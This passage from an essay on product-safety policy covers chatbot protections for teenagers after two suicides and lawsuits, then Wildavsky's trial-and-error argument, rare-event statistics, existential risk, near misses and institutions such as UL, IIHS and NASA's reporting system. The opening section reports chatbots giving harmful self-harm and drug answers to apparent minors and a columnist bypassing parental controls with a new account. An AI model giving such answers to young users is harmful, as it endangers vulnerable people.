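Character.AI acted almost eight months after Sewell's death and OpenAI more than five months after Adam's, but each did so within weeks of being sued. The companies may not have known about the deaths before the lawsuits. But the Raines allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If so, the company had automated warnings but no procedure that led a person to act on them.

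Neither company had to invent much, because games consoles and phones had offered parental controls for many years and search engines already showed helpline numbers. OpenAI had published a plan for catastrophic risks from its models in 2023, almost two years before it gave parents any controls. The hazard was also known. Google had declined to release an earlier chatbot built by Character.AI's founders, partly over concerns about safety. The response was fast in large part because an update to a chatbot reaches every user at once, whereas latch refrigerators stayed in people's yards for decades.

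Google showed some foresight when it announced safeguards for teenagers using Bard, its chatbot at the time, in November 2023, before either death. The safeguards aimed to keep unsafe material, such as advice about illegal drugs, out of Bard's answers, whereas the lawsuits are largely about teenagers becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

Chatbots have done poorly in outside tests of their protections for children. In August 2025, shortly before the Raines sued, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a study in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They judged 53% of 1,200 responses harmful. After the parental controls came out, a *Washington Post* columnist got past them within minutes by logging out and creating a new account. Age estimation is meant to prevent this, since it doesn't depend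 on a linked account.

California's law on companion chatbots fits the trigger view. State senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2025, three months after Garcia's lawsuit and before Adam Raine died. The Raines sued about two weeks before the final votes, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October. Since January 2026, operators have needed a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

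On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill might amount to a total ban. Two widely reported deaths helped to pass a bill made up mostly of warnings and procedures, but they were not enough to enact one that would have required a company to consider the danger before offering its product to children.

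British and European law played a smaller part in this. Some chatbots may fall outside the Online Safety Act because they are neither search engines nor services where users meet each other. Wood's second study could not establish what had driven the recent changes to chatbots, but suggested that the American lawsuits and state laws may have contributed. It recommends safety tests before launch for high-risk services, which would be much closer to how medicines are approved than to anything social media companies have faced. The British government has not gone that far, but it plans to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual content and to stop other chatbots from offering them sexual role-play. Its first regulations, due before Parliament by the end of 2026, deal with social media, and it has promised the rest by July 2027.

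## When learning from accidents works, and when harm is too rare or too large

Character.AI and OpenAI added many of their protections for teenagers only after teenagers had died. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that the obvious response, making every company prove that its product is safe before anyone uses it, would often make people less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that a society usually does better by learning from its errors than by trying to prevent all of them.

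### The case for trial and error

Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation and resilience. According to his definitions, quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, anticipation means trying to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, and resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared. A rule that keeps a drug off the market until its maker shows it is safe is a form of anticipation. An industry that can quickly develop a drug for a new disease provides resilience.

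One argument for resilience is that nobody can tell in advance which dangers are real. Wildavsky made it in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist* dated 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island. He wrote that the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred. Suppose engineers can think of 2,000 ways the invented heater might injure somebody, but only four will ever happen. If ruling out each one costs $100,000, ruling out all 2,000 in advance costs $200 million, while fixing only the four real faults after they appear costs $400,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, waiting is the better policy unless the faults kill about 20 or more people before the company fixes them.

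Wildavsky also thought that forbidding risky trials would leave older dangers in place. Early models of a machine are rarely reliable, and engineers improve them by finding out how they fail. He wrote that the steam engine would never have survived a rule that allowed no errors. Self-driving cars are a more recent example. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, points out that these cars would improve much faster if they were widely used. In a country with 30,000 road deaths a year, replacing every driver with a system only 10% safer would save 3,000 lives for each year otherwise spent waiting for a nearly perfect one. The decline in new drugs after 1962 may be a similar loss, to the extent that regulation caused it.

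A third argument is that precautions use up money that would otherwise make people healthier. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, quotes Peter Huber's estimate that a 15% rise in income would reduce a 45-year-old manufacturing worker's risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. This probably overstates the effect of a pay rise, since richer people also tend to be better educated, and illness lowers earnings. The argument is stronger against very expensive rules than against cheap precautions such as a $3 tilt switch.

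The sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, accepted much of this but objected that Wildavsky gave little weight to fairness. The people harmed by an error often don't benefit from the trial. Children who suffocated in refrigerators, for instance, had not agreed to the risk posed by the latch.

Short also questioned Wildavsky's argument from history, which was that society has become safer while continually introducing new hazards, so the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that some of the improvement came from governments monitoring public health, which is a kind of anticipation. The inference is also unreliable if a few technologies can do enormous damage. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 new technologies each bring benefits worth $10 billion, and the other one does $50 trillion of damage. On average, a new technology then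 does $40 billion of net harm, but there is a 90% chance that the first 100 are all beneficial.

In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. A decade earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils.

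This exception is hard to fit into the rest of the theory. According to Short, the book favors anticipation only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it, and otherwise recommends relying more on resilience. Neither condition concerns the size of the harm. A new and poorly understood danger that might kill millions of people would therefore call for resilience, even though it might destroy the institutions people would need to recover.

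### Five conditions for learning from harm

Waiting comes out better in the heater calculation because the company can find and fix the faults after a few deaths. Trial and error works only if the harm has five properties, and the harm from many products has only some of them.

| Harm must be | Why | Example that fits | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | A modest number of uses must reveal it | Baby walkers falling down stairs | A side effect in one patient in 10,000 |
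| Bounded | The first errors must not cost more than the lesson is worth | A fire in one house | An engineered virus that spreads between people |
| Traceable | Somebody must connect the harm to the product | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Heart attacks among people taking Vioxx |
| Quickly visible | People must notice it before many more are exposed | A swallowed button battery | Asbestos, which can cause cancer decades later |
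| Survivable | Somebody must be left to use the lesson | A contaminated batch of medicine | A war that destroys civilisation |

Whether people learn from a harm can depend more on how easily they can trace it to its cause than on the number of victims. If a drug causes 1,000 cases of a rare deformity, doctors will soon start asking what the mothers took. But if it causes 1,000 extra heart attacks in a country that already has 800,000 a year, the total rises by about 0.1%, which is too little for any doctor to notice among the patients in one clinic.

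When a product's harm takes years to appear, more people are exposed before anyone discovers the mistake. Suppose a product causes a disease 20 years after people first use it, and a million new people start using it every year. By the time the first patients fall ill, 20 million people have been exposed, and a ban then would come too late to protect them.

Even when harm has all five properties, people may be slow to learn from it, as they were with airbag deaths.

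### What a clean record can prove

Rare harms cause trouble for trial and error because a dangerous product can easily have a perfect record. Suppose that each use of a product has the same small probability *p* of causing a disaster, and that the uses are independent. The probability of getting through *n* uses without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often treat a value of *p* as ruled out if it would produce so good a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives this test is the solution of

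(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three.

If nobody suffers a particular injury in a trial of 3,000 patients, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If two million people then take the drug, it could injure 2,000 of them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, adds that they should ask how thoroughly a trial looked for injuries before they trust a report that there were none. If doctors in the trial noticed only half of the cases, the true rate could be as high as one in 500.

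Drug regulators expect companies to use the rule, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule gives an upper limit, the highest injury rate that the evidence has not excluded, which may be much higher than the true rate. Even a drug that never causes the injury would get the same limit of one in 1,000.

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used similar reasoning for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the US were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 is about 2.75, in units of 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of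 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to drive that far.

A car twice as safe as a human driver would probably fail this test, because it would be expected to cause 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and would have only a 22% chance of causing none. After one death, the company would need about 435 million miles in total to reach the same level of confidence. Each substantial change to the software also makes the earlier miles less relevant. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, at least for deaths and injuries.

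Fleets have become much larger since then, but they drove most of their miles on public roads, often with passengers on board. Society is therefore partly learning about these cars in the way Wildavsky recommended. This is reasonable as long as crashes happen one at a time and companies can stop the fleet when they find a fault. Minor collisions can reveal some faults early because they are much more frequent than deaths. A software error that made every car accelerate on the same morning would violate the condition that harm must be bounded, and counting separate crashes would not have measured its likelihood.

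The problem is worse for catastrophes that could happen only once or twice in a lifetime. If a technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of 50 years without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Most societies that took this risk for 50 years would avoid a catastrophe, and many of their citizens would think the warnings had been exaggerated.

Those 50 years provide some evidence, but not much. Suppose somebody starts out thinking that a yearly risk of 1% and one of 0.1% are equally likely. After 50 clean years, the probability of the lower figure rises from 50% to 61%. Ruling out a 1% yearly risk at the usual 95% level would take 299 clean years, and few technologies stay the same for that long.

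### Disasters that nobody can learn from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument against relying on trial and error for the largest harms in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one where the adverse outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. People learned to manage familiar dangers, such as poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics, because these happened many times.
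2. Learning in this way requires somebody who can act on the lesson after the disaster.
3. After an existential disaster nobody can, either because everyone is dead or because the damage is permanent.
4. Humanity therefore has to foresee such disasters and pay to prevent them before the first one happens.

Much of the argument follows from the definition of an existential risk, since a disaster that people could recover from would not count as one. The argument does not establish whether any particular technology poses such a risk. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Steve Fuller argued that humans lack the power to build a weapon that could annihilate everyone, but are strong enough to recover from the errors of normal science. Past recoveries give this some support, but the dispute is about disasters larger than any that have occurred.

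Bostrom also wrote that there is "no opportunity to learn from errors" with these risks, which seems too strong. Although nobody could learn from the final disaster, people may learn from a smaller one with the same cause. If a mild virus escapes through a faulty laboratory filter, the staff can replace the filter before anyone works there with a deadly virus. A limited incident that reveals a much larger danger in time to act on it is called a warning shot, and part of the disagreement about advanced AI is over whether one will come. Bostrom's argument is strongest when the small failures and the large one have different causes, or when the first serious failure is too large to recover from.

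Even when people foresee a danger, they may not pay to prevent it. Bostrom points out that reducing an existential risk is a global public good, meaning that every country benefits whether or not it contributes. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A country with 4% of the world's people gets only $4 billion of that, so it would lose money by paying the whole cost alone. There is no world parliament to make all countries pay, whereas a national parliament can make all heater manufacturers fit a switch.

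Waiting for accidents before making a product safer can be a bad policy even when the harm isn't existential. Humanity would survive a product that killed a million people in a week, but a safer second version would hardly justify having released the first. Nearly all the products in the histories of medicines, cars and household goods hurt people in much smaller numbers, which is one reason societies could tolerate learning from their accidents.

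### Whether survivors undercount disasters

Some philosophers and scientists think a long history of survival is even less reassuring than the rule of three implies, because no one survives to record a disaster that kills everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that risk estimates based on history therefore understate the deadliest risks.

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as a supervolcano eruption, in a given period. It happens with probability *P*, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, then out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption makes 550 inhabited planets. Only 50 of these, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past, but the true probability of an eruption was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

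In general, the share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). Dividing the true probability *P* by this share gives the size of the underestimate:

(1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*.

As *Q* approaches zero, this figure grows without limit. Ćirković and his colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly have killed everyone. They thought the effect mattered for asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and very strong solar flares when scientists rely mainly on traces left on Earth. Evidence from elsewhere can reduce the problem. For example, astronomers can count asteroids with telescopes, and that count does not depend on which ones have already hit us.

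Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning ignores the evidence our survival provides. If we knew that the probability was one in two, we should expect survivors to find a catastrophe in only one period out of 11. But we don't know the probability, and our survival is evidence that it is low. Thomas shows that over a long history the two effects cancel out, so the frequency that survivors observe is a reasonable estimate of the true one.

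Suppose there are a million dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two, and a million safer planets, where it is one in 11. On both kinds, 10% of eruptions leave survivors. After 11 periods, about 540 dangerous planets and 38,600 safer ones have survivors whose records show exactly one eruption. People with such records are therefore on a safer planet about 99% of the time, where the recorded frequency matches the true one. Multiplying that frequency by 5.5 would make them badly overestimate the risk there.

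The analogy behind the anthropic shadow is a fishing net with six-inch holes, which catches no small fish however many are in the pond. Thomas points out that the holes in the net are normally no evidence about the fish, whereas a planet's survival does depend on how often eruptions happen. He also imagines a Martian watching Earth from a safe distance. Its records have no gap, because it could have seen humanity die out, so it would estimate the risk from the observed frequency. Somebody on Earth with the same facts should reach the same estimate.

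The criticism seems right to me for the simple model, but it depends on contested views about how to reason from one's own existence, and the methods for doing so are still changing.

 

The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* also argued against correcting for the effect, but described its conclusion as extremely uncertain. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose a framework that uses all the evidence a person has while allowing that that evidence could have been different. They apply it to the abundance of life in the universe, not to disasters.

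If Thomas is right, a very long record can be strong evidence of safety. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a one in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million. But this covers only dangers that were present throughout, such as volcanoes and asteroids. Nobody has a record of that length for a technology invented in the last century, so the 60% chance of 50 years without a catastrophe is enough reason not to wait for one, even without the anthropic shadow.

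### How people read near misses

The main reply to these arguments is that disasters are rare but near misses are common, so people will get plenty of warning. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, 1991) describes how organisations with very few accidents can still learn by studying each one in great detail and by treating near misses as if they had been accidents. Airlines, for example, can learn from two aircraft that nearly collide.

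But March and his colleagues noticed that a near miss supports two opposite lessons. When a pilot avoids a collision at the last moment, the event is evidence both that collisions can happen and that pilots can avoid them. An airline can't tell from the facts alone which lesson it should draw.

Counting near misses does not solve the problem of rare events. Suppose a technology has had one near miss a year for 50 years and no disaster. By the rule of three, each near miss could still have had up to about a 6% chance of becoming a disaster, so the yearly risk could be that high. Fifty years with no near misses or disasters would give the same limit. Near misses help when somebody investigates how close each one came to disaster. If two of three safeguards failed in each near miss, and tests show that the third fails one time in 20, the yearly risk is about 5%, and engineers know which part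 to improve.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley describe an experiment in which participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped some checks under time pressure. The manager's decisions were always the same, but some participants read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and others that it had succeeded only because of luck. Participants judged the lucky manager much as they judged the successful one, and far more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

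In another exercise, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through weather that might damage it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk. The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 followed a similar pattern. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on many earlier launches without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. On *Columbia*'s last flight, a piece of foam damaged the wing, and all seven astronauts died.

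These experiments used imaginary decisions, and participants lost nothing if they chose badly. Feeling reassured can also be sensible. An owner whose house is undamaged after a hurricane passes directly over it has learned that the house is strong, but would have learned nothing about the house if the hurricane had turned away at the last moment.

How people hear about a near miss also affects what they do. In a 2012 paper with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. This held for decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deepwater oil drilling. So near misses can warn people, but someone may have to point out how much depended on luck. Near-miss reporting schemes are partly meant to do this.

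Some near misses did lead to new laws, including America's narrow escape from thalidomide and the lead-painted toys of 2007. In both cases journalists told the public what might have happened, and with thalidomide they could also show the harm it had done in other countries. A near miss that only a company's engineers know about has no such publicity or evidence of harm elsewhere, and those engineers may be under pressure to meet a launch date.

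### How much to pay for harms that have not happened

If accidents and near misses can both fail to give a warning, one response is to guard against every catastrophe that anyone can imagine, an approach usually called the precautionary principle. San Francisco adopted a version in 2003, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Wildavsky and Wildavsky compare the principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. They object that the principle's supporters ignore the harm that precautions can do.

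San Francisco's wording rules out only one excuse for delay, so it does not require unlimited spending. But the comparison with Pascal identifies a real problem. At $10 million a life, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, before counting any future generations. A precaution that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion is then worth $80 million, and one that lowers it by one in a million is worth $80 billion. We cannot determine from any record which figure is right. By the rule of three, it would take three million years without the event to show that a yearly risk is below one in a million. An advocate who persuades officials to accept the higher figure can therefore justify spending 1,000 times as much without any new evidence.

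The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein sought a position between ignoring such harms and accepting any sacrifice to avoid them. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that the strongest versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves, because they forbid every risky action when the alternatives carry risks too. A ban on electric heaters would prevent some fires, but some people would burn wood indoors instead and others would be cold, so the principle would forbid both the heaters and the ban.

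In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic harms, under which governments need not wait for proof before acting. He thought they should take even an unlikely catastrophe seriously and count its full effects, including the social disruption that might follow. They may also pay somewhat more than the expected loss to guard against it. For example, a family with a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing a $500,000 house has an expected loss of $500 a year. It might sensibly pay $800 a year for insurance, but not $50,000. Governments should also choose the cheapest precaution that works and check whether it creates dangers of its own.

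Sometimes experts cannot estimate even roughly how likely a harm is. Sunstein thought it could then make sense to choose the policy with the least bad worst case, provided that the policy does not cost too much or risk a catastrophe itself. This approach would rarely justify strict precautions for heaters or toys, because the harm they can do is limited and companies can recall them. It could justify strict precautions for a product that might start an epidemic.

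Sunstein's approach is more useful than either waiting or a blanket ban, but someone still has to decide which imagined catastrophes are plausible enough to count. As Wildavsky wrote in 1979, "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." Officials can ask for a physical mechanism, a small experiment or evidence from a related accident before they spend much money. They can also start with cheap, easily reversed precautions, such as a delay of a few months for tests, in case the theory turns out to be wrong.

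## Institutions that look for danger before anyone is hurt

Some organisations routinely run safety experiments and study minor mishaps, without waiting for a scare. Testing laboratories try to make new appliances catch fire, insurers crash new cars into barriers, and pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, the US space agency. Engineers also analyse designs for faults, and companies have a reason to pay for this work because they could be sued. These methods probably prevent many ordinary injuries. They help much less with very rare or very large harms unless they can reveal a danger that has never hurt anyone.

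### Insurers and testing laboratories

In 1892 fire insurers considered refusing to cover the World's Fair that Chicago was building for 1893. Miles of electrical wiring, much of it an untried type, ran close to walls of plaster and jute, and the insurers remembered the fire that had destroyed much of the city in 1871. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring, and then agreed to insure the fair. Only a few electrical fires broke out, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), Underwriters Laboratories' own history.

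Merrill had earlier urged his employers, a Boston insurers' association, to test electrical equipment before the public could buy it, but they turned him down. After the fair, insurers and some electrical manufacturers agreed to fund the testing, without a great electrical disaster to prompt them. In 1894 Merrill opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire station, and it grew into Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The insurers lost money whenever a building burned, and unlike a court, they could act before a fire by withholding cover.

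By the early 1920s, certification worked like this:

1. The manufacturer described the product, sent samples and paid a fee, which it owed whether or not the product passed.
2. UL's engineers tested the samples under harsh conditions to find the point at which they failed. In 1916 this took a month on average, and about half of products passed.
3. A council of outside experts, many of them from insurance companies, reviewed the findings.
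4. If the product passed, the manufacturer could put UL's label on it. Inspectors then visited the factory, and UL retested the product at least once a year.

Manufacturers' fees have paid for UL's testing since 1917. This is a conflict of interest, though UL reduces it by charging whether or not a product passes. UL split into three bodies in 2022, and the one that tests products is a for-profit company.

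The label was voluntary when UL introduced it in 1906, but it became hard to do without because other people started to insist on certified products. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes how this works for the National Electrical Code, a set of wiring rules published by a private association. Many state and local governments routinely adopt the code as law, and testing laboratories, insurers, inspectors and distributors follow it too. Few people may be willing to install a product that the code leaves out.

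Established firms can abuse this power. In 1980 the makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed the association's annual meeting with new members whose only job was to vote against allowing plastic pipes in the code. They won the vote, but a court later ruled that they were not immune from antitrust law.

Since September 2023, New York City has prohibited selling or renting out an e-bike or electric scooter unless an accredited laboratory has certified its battery and electrical system. Streetsblog NYC (2025) describes the law as part of a wave of reactive measures after battery fires increased in 2022 and 2023. The standards already existed, so the case fits the trigger view.

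The figures below for lithium-ion battery fires in the city from 2021 to 2023 come from UL Standards & Engagement, the nonprofit that now writes UL's standards. The 2024 figures come from FDNY's *Local Law 40 of 2023* (2025), the 2025 figures from Wuthmann's *FDNY data shows lithium-ion battery fires on track to surpass last year's* (2026), and the 2026 figures from BKReader's *NYC Council Seeks Answers as Lithium-Ion Battery Fires Increase*.

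| Year | Fires | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 104 | 4 |
| 2022 | 200 | 6 |
| 2023 | 268 | 18 |
| 2024 | 279 | 6 |
| 2025 | 292 | 1 |
| 2026, to November | 406 | 9 |

UL Standards & Engagement gave its standards much of the credit when deaths fell to one in 2025, which now looks premature. Six of the nine deaths in 2026 came from one house fire on 5 November. Because a single fire can change the yearly total so much, neither the fall nor the rise is strong evidence about the effect of certification. The number of fires never fell. Lebowitz (2026), in *Everyone Should Be Furious*, reports that many older batteries are wearing out and that people throw them away with ordinary rubbish. Garbage trucks had 87 battery fires in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The law applies to new sales, so it left old products in people's homes, as the Refrigerator Safety Act did.

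A laboratory can miss dangers that its tests don't measure. In UL's first official test, in March 1894, Merrill correctly found that asbestos paper was fireproof but did not keep out moisture. UL and other fire experts went on to help make asbestos popular in houses and schools. It probably saved many people from fires, but its fibres later proved deadly to people who inhaled them, which a fire test could not have revealed.

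### Crash-test ratings

A carmaker can legally sell a car with a bad crash-test rating, but buyers may choose another one. NHTSA, which taxpayers fund, has published crash-test results since the late 1970s. Euro NCAP, which several European governments and motoring clubs support, has published them since 1997. American insurers fund separate ratings by IIHS, whose engineers crash a car with dummies inside, measure the damage to both, and rate the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

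By 2012 most new cars did well in IIHS's original frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. That year IIHS introduced a test at the same speed in which only 25% of the width hits the barrier, to imitate the front corner of a car hitting a tree or pole. Such a crash bypasses the main structure that absorbs the impact, and most cars at first earned poor or marginal ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* reports that 13 manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and that nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating.

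Manufacturers have also responded faster. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) found that the share of tested vehicles with a good rating rose by about two percentage points a year in the original frontal test, and by six in the 2012 one. IIHS researchers think this is because ratings have become an important marketing tool. Better design software may also have helped.

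Cars with good crash test ratings seem to protect drivers better in real crashes. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* compared drivers in police-reported frontal crashes, adjusting for driver age and sex and for vehicle type and weight. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. Other improvements in the same cars could explain some of the difference, because the comparison did not separate out their effects.

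The usual complaint about safety tests is that firms design products just to pass them. IIHS at first ran the 2012 test only on the driver's side, since every car has a driver but not always a passenger. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven sport utility vehicles that had earned a good rating on the driver's side. Only one earned a good rating on the passenger's side and one was rated poor, according to The Day's *Passenger side protection added to IIHS safety qualifications*. Strengthening a car to pass can even raise the risk of injury. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* found this in three of the redesigned models it examined, where the stiffer structure slowed the car more abruptly and the belts and airbags did not make up for it.

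IIHS deals with this by adding tests. It began rating passenger-side protection in 2017, and in 2022 it put a dummy in the back seat, where safety had not kept up with the front. A car now needs a good rating in the back-seat test to win any IIHS award. IIHS reports that Hyundai changed the rear belt buckles on one model in November 2025, and that only cars built after the change qualify for the top award.

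An IIHS spokesman told Carrier Management (2025) that all of the institute's tests start from data on real crashes. Many people therefore have to be hurt in similar ways before a test is created, though no single famous accident is needed. The tests can also take a long time to change the cars people drive. In 2018, 23 years after the original test began, only 64% of registered vehicles had a good rating in it.

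### Looking for faults on paper

Engineers can search for dangers in a design before they build anything. In failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military set out in a procedure in 1949, a team lists each part, the ways it could fail and what would happen next. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (how bad the result would be), occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection (how likely the factory's checks are to miss it), and multiplies the three scores to rank the failures. The manufacturer pays for the analysis, and most of the expense is engineers' time.

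Here is a short version for the invented heater with a tilt switch.

| Failure | Result | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt switch jams in the "on" position | House fire if the heater falls | 10 | 3 | 7 | 210 |
| Cord insulation cracks | Serious electric shock | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Thermostat sticks | Surface hot enough to burn skin | 6 | 4 | 3 | 72 |
| Power light fails | Owner thinks the heater is off | 2 | 6 | 2 | 24 |

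The tilt switch ranks first, so suppose the firm tests it by tipping over every heater before it leaves the factory. That would catch most jammed switches, cutting the detection score to 2 and the product of the scores to 60. The thermostat would then rank above the switch, even though a stuck thermostat causes burns and a jammed switch can kill a family. The scores are only rankings, so multiplying them can hide the worst outcomes. In 2019, American and German car-industry bodies stopped multiplying the scores and adopted a table that gives severity more weight.

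A fault tree works in the other direction. Engineers start with an outcome they want to avoid and ask what would have to go wrong to produce it. Suppose the heater also has a cut-out that turns it off if it overheats. A fallen heater then keeps running only if both of these things happen:

- the tilt switch fails, which it does in one fall in 1,000
- the cut-out fails, which it does in one fall in 500

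If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 1/1,000 × 1/500, or one in 500,000. With a million falls a year, about two heaters would keep running. If either failure alone were enough to keep a heater running, there would be about 3,000. But if both devices cut the power through the same relay, and the relay sticks once in 10,000 falls, about 100 more heaters would keep running each year. An engineer who treats the devices as independent would miss nearly all of the risk.

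Neither method needs an accident to start it. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s to study how a Minuteman nuclear missile might launch by mistake, which had never happened. Like other early design changes, this work leaves little evidence when it succeeds, so its failures are easier to see. When Boeing analysed new flight software on the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. In two crashes in 2018 and 2019, the pilots faced several alarms at once and could not regain control, and 346 people died.

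### Near-miss reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

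The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets aviation workers report such events in confidence, opened in April 1976. The crash explains why it opened then, but the idea was older. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* notes that people saw the value of voluntary reports during the Second World War, and that witnesses at hearings in 1958 raised the need for a national system.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays most of the cost but does not run the system. It realised that pilots would not confess to the body that could suspend their licences, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains, so it asked NASA to collect the reports. The FAA also offers an incentive. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if:

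- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it

Two analysts, typically former pilots or controllers, read each report within five working days. If they see a hazard, they send an alert that names no one to whoever can fix it. They may call the reporter for details. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, destroy the original and add selected reports to a public database. People often take a near miss as a sign of safety, so it probably helps that the analysts work for neither the pilot nor the airline.

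NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of more than 2.3 million reports, with over 10,000 now typically arriving each month. They have led to about 8,150 alerts, or one for every 280 reports. Many of the fixes are small. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could misread in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed aircraft circling in different directions over the same point. The reports also contributed to a 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

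NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports doesn't show this either, because it rises both when flying becomes more dangerous and when pilots become more willing to report. ACSF (2026), a review of similar reports from business aviation, concludes that they show where the risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed. Resources may also limit what analysts notice. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that her staff fully processed only 20% of reports and that funding had been flat since 1997.

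### The threat of a lawsuit

When an injured customer wins a product liability case, the firm or its insurer pays, and other firms may change their designs to avoid similar payouts. Customers eventually bear much of the cost through higher prices. Courts developed this law from individual injuries, so its development did not depend on a national scandal.

Investors take lawsuits seriously. Kip Viscusi, writing for the Cato Institute, describes a study of 29 product liability cases, which found that share prices fell significantly after awards against a company and after newspapers reported a pending case. Some evidence suggests that managers take lawsuits seriously too. Rose-Ackerman mentions a study of woodworking firms that largely obeyed workplace safety standards although the government rarely enforced them. Its author suspected that the firms feared having to pay injured workers more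 if they broke a standard.

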